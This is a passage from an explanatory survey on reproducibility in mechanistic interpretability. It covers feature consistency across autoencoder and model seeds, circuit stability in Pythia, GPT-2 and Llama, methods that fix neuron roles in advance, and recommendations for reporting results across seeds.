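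The predictor worked almost as well on larger Pythia models. On GPT-2 it first did worse than chance, because one of the measurements varied over a much wider range there. With the measurements rescaled, it was right about 77% of the time. Someone with a single autoencoder can use the method to identify which features to distrust, but it predicts only whether features survive a new autoencoder seed.

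### Separating the two seeds

Lim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lan and colleagues, which found that the overall arrangement of features recurs across models, especially in the middle layers. But a similar arrangement does not guarantee that any particular feature will return when the language model is retrained.

A better test would be to train several language models and several autoencoders on each. Comparing autoencoders trained on the same model would show how much their features vary even when the model stays the same. If two autoencoders shared 42% of their features when trained on the same model and 40% when trained on separately trained models, the new model seed would have added little variation. If the second figure were 10%, the new seed would have added a lot.

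Features from separately trained models have to be compared by their activity on the same text. The models have different internal coordinates, so the angle between a direction in one and a direction in the other is meaningless until the coordinates are aligned.

### Circuits keep their steps and change their heads

A circuit is a small part of a network that is enough to reproduce the network's behaviour on a task. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many checkpoints over 300 billion training tokens. They searched for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance on a task.

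In the task they studied most closely, the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The circuit has three steps:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice.
2. A second group of heads uses this information to steer later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output, while other heads lower the probability of the repeated name.

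Individual heads gained and lost functions during training. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a name-mover head after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Another head had learned to continue sequences, for example by predicting "Friday" after "Thursday". It lost this ability late in training, just as a head six layers later became better at it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed stable.

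Tigges and colleagues tested whether the steps stayed the same by disrupting the connections that each step relies on. This generally did more than 50% as much damage as disrupting all the connections that could matter at that point, and more than 70% for the final step. These percentages did not change sharply when heads changed function. The larger models used much the same steps, although some also had heads that detect duplicate tokens, which the 160M model's circuit lacked.

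These results support claims about function and relation over claims about particular heads. But they compare checkpoints and model sizes, not seeds. A later checkpoint inherits most of its structure from an earlier one, while a run with a new seed starts from scratch. Xu's comparison of six seeds on a codeword task, described earlier, is more direct evidence, and even the layers varied between those seeds. The tasks are also simple, and Tigges and colleagues expect that harder ones might allow more than one algorithm.

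### The same model can yield different circuits

To tell whether two circuits differ because of the seed, we need to know how much the circuit-finding method's results vary on a single model. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this for GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on three standard tasks. They used bootstrap resampling, drawing 100 new data sets from the original examples with repeats allowed, and searched for the circuit again with each one.

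The Jaccard index of two circuits is the number of connections they share divided by the number that occur in at least one of them. The average was 0.561, so two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. The network was identical every time, so the differences came entirely from the choice of examples.

Changing the method's settings could have a larger effect. In one Llama model, two common variants produced circuits with 10 and 28 connections for the same task, with only three in common.

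One reason is that a connection's importance varies from input to input. Even when Méloux and colleagues measured it exactly, its standard deviation was often about half its average. The fast approximations that most researchers use added noise. Small differences in score then changed which connections were kept, which produced different circuits. Several circuits may also explain the behaviour equally well, in which case more data would not single out one. The experiments fit this explanation but don't prove it.

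Tigges and colleagues found their circuits with one of these fast approximations, so some of the changes in circuit membership they saw between checkpoints may be measurement noise. Their evidence for the three steps is stronger because it comes from disrupting connections directly.

Models trained from two seeds may well work in the same way even if the circuits found in them have a Jaccard index of 0.56, because the circuit search can give different results on the same model. A study needs to repeat the search on each model to separate this variation from differences between seeds.

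### Assigning roles in advance

Many of these problems would disappear if each neuron did the same job in every run. Starting every run from the same weights does not ensure this. Kwok and colleagues found that a tiny disturbance early in training can lead to a different solution.

*Beyond Structural Symmetries* studies a stronger intervention, in which each neuron has a permanent identity. The network uses the weights

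F + D × W,

multiplied entry by entry. F and D are the same in every run and never change, while W is trainable and starts at random. F gives each neuron its own fixed component, and D can scale some trainable weights or switch them off. This form covers a 2024 design by Derek Lim, Theo Putterman and others, which fixes a random selection of weights, and the fixed random vectors that Ziyin, Xu and Chuang used to stop neurons from merging.

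The fixed component makes some roles cheaper than others. Suppose neuron 1 has the fixed weights (2, 0) and neuron 2 has (0, 2), and the task requires one neuron with total weights (2, 1) and one with (1, 2). The trainable weights have to supply the difference:

| Assignment | Trainable weights of neuron 1 | Trainable weights of neuron 2 | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 takes (2, 1), neuron 2 takes (1, 2) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 2 |
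| Neuron 1 takes (1, 2), neuron 2 takes (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | (2, −1) | 10 |

Both assignments compute the same function, but the second needs five times the squared weight. Weight decay penalizes that, and gradient descent often favours small weights even without it. Independent runs should therefore tend towards the first assignment.

The researchers trained pairs of networks and measured how well neuron i in one network correlated with neuron i in the other. When the fixed weights were large enough, pairing neurons by index was nearly as good as the best possible pairing. For handwritten-digit classifiers, they could also average the weights of two separately trained networks without matching the neurons first. This worked only partly for larger networks trained on CIFAR-10.

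Making the neurons formally different is not enough to make training runs agree about their roles. When some weights were permanently set to zero and no other fixed values were added, no two neurons had the same form, but the runs still disagreed. A neuron that receives no input from one pixel can usually get the same information from neighbouring pixels, so it can still take over another neuron's role with little effect on the network's performance.

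The data matter for a similar reason. A neuron's fixed weights affect its behaviour only along directions in which the inputs vary. If the inputs vary in just two directions, the fixed weights of 64 neurons amount to 64 points in a plane, and some of these points will be close together. Those neurons can swap roles cheaply. In an experiment on artificial data, the researchers averaged two trained networks and measured how much training accuracy fell:

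| Directions in which the data vary | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2 | 46.4 percentage points |
| 8 | 15.7 |
| 32 | 6.1 |

Large fixed weights make units' roles stable but leave less for training to determine, so the network behaves more like a collection of random features, as in lazy training. A two-layer rectifier network of this kind provably cannot approximate certain functions well if its trainable weights stay small compared with the fixed ones. The method also helps only if every run uses the same F and D, so it cannot align models that already exist. The main tests used small image networks, so it is unclear whether a large language model could have stable roles without losing performance.

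*Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam, 2026) addresses a rotational symmetry within each attention head. A head's attention depends only on inner products between query and key vectors, so rotating both sets of vectors together leaves it unchanged. The method breaks this symmetry by adding untrained random biases that give each head a preferred direction, with a similar change for the value vectors. In models with 124 million parameters, this made some simple, memory-saving optimizers much more competitive and let heads amplify particular classes of tokens in a way that researchers can read from the weights. However, the method does not remove the freedom to exchange heads, so it does not determine which head takes which role.

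### What a reproducible study should report

Barez and colleagues note recent calls for falsifiable and reproducible claims in interpretability research. Researchers who report findings about single units first need to say which kind of correspondence they mean, because each kind needs a different test.

| Claim | What to repeat | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| A unit with this job exists | Training, with new model seeds | The test for the job, and how many runs pass it |
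| It is at a certain depth | Training, with new model seeds | Its layer in every run |
| It forms at a certain time | Training, with closely spaced checkpoints | The definition of onset, and the spread between runs |
| A tool finds a certain feature | The tool on one model, then on new models | The matching method, threshold, chance level and unmatched share |
| A circuit explains a behaviour | The search on resampled data and with other settings, then on new models | The overlap, and the effect of switching the circuit off |

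Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable only if the circuits found in at least 100 resampled data sets have an average Jaccard index above 0.8. Two circuits of 100 connections each have an index of 0.8 when they share about 89 connections. They offer the 0.8 threshold as a starting point for discussion. They also recommend varying how strongly the experiment disrupts the input, since this can change which connections seem important. For autoencoders, Song and colleagues want researchers to routinely report a consistency score, ideally broken down by how often features are active.

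The number of seeds limits how general a claim can be. If a fraction p of all runs lacks a certain head, the chance that n independent runs all have it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that n successes leave reasonably open:

| Runs, all with the head | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 9 | 28% |
| 36 | 8% |

Five seeds can be enough to show that a finding was not a fluke of one run, but they are too few to show that it is nearly universal. Reporting whether the runs differed in initial weights, data order or both also helps.

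Researchers who switch heads off should choose their random control heads from the same layer as the heads being tested, which Xu did not do when testing the layer-0 heads. They should also switch off several heads together, since spare induction heads can replace one another.

Few groups can afford to train a large language model several times. Trott recommends using public collections such as Pythia and OLMo 2, and notes that a study of position or relation does not need checkpoints from throughout training. When a model has been trained with only one seed, researchers can still resample the data, retrain the autoencoder and vary the settings of their method. These checks take much less compute than retraining the model. They show whether a finding is reliable for that model, but not whether another seed would produce it.
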